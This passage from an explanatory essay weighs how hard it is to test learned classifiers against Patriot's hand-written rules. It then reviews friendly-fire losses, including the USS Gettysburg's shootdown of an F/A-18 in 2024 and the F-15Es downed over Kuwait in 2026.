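100 × 100 × 100 × 2 = 2,000,000,

and a computer could try all of them, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a machine learned it. A small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has

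256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,082

possible versions, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Patriot's real inputs include a track's history, so they are more numerous than in the first example, but they are far closer to it than to the second. A learned classifier that works from a few radar measurements would be much easier to check than one that works from pictures.

Reading the software's rules could have exposed the danger to the Tornado, but probably not the danger to the Hornet. In the Hornet's case, the software seems to have applied its rules to a track whose motion was wrong. ARI describes accidents with older systems as understandable in retrospect, yet experts still disagree about what the batteries were tracking when they shot down White's Hornet.

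Repairs are also easier to check in a system with hand-written rules, because engineers can narrow one rule and know roughly which tracks the change will affect. Retraining a model to fix one error can change its answers elsewhere, so testers have more to recheck after every fix. An enemy can also corrupt a model's training data, an attack with no close equivalent in Patriot's hand-written rules. On most of these points, Patriot was easier to check than a trained model.

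### Two later losses

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. US Central Command said the ship had fired on the jet by mistake. The ship also fired a surface-to-air missile at a second F/A-18 but missed. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

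As in 2003, a crew under threat mistook friendly aircraft on their way home for missiles. But the published findings centred on the ship's crew, their training and their coordination with the rest of the carrier group, and do not establish that automated classification by Aegis, the ship's combat system, caused the mistake. The loss shows that the Navy's long effort after the Vincennes disaster to train crews for ambiguous situations has not eliminated this kind of error.

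In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the aircraft by mistake, but did not name the weapon. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, but the Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with initial accounts, that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles. If that is right, Patriot's classification software did not cause the losses. Whether other automated systems contributed is unknown.
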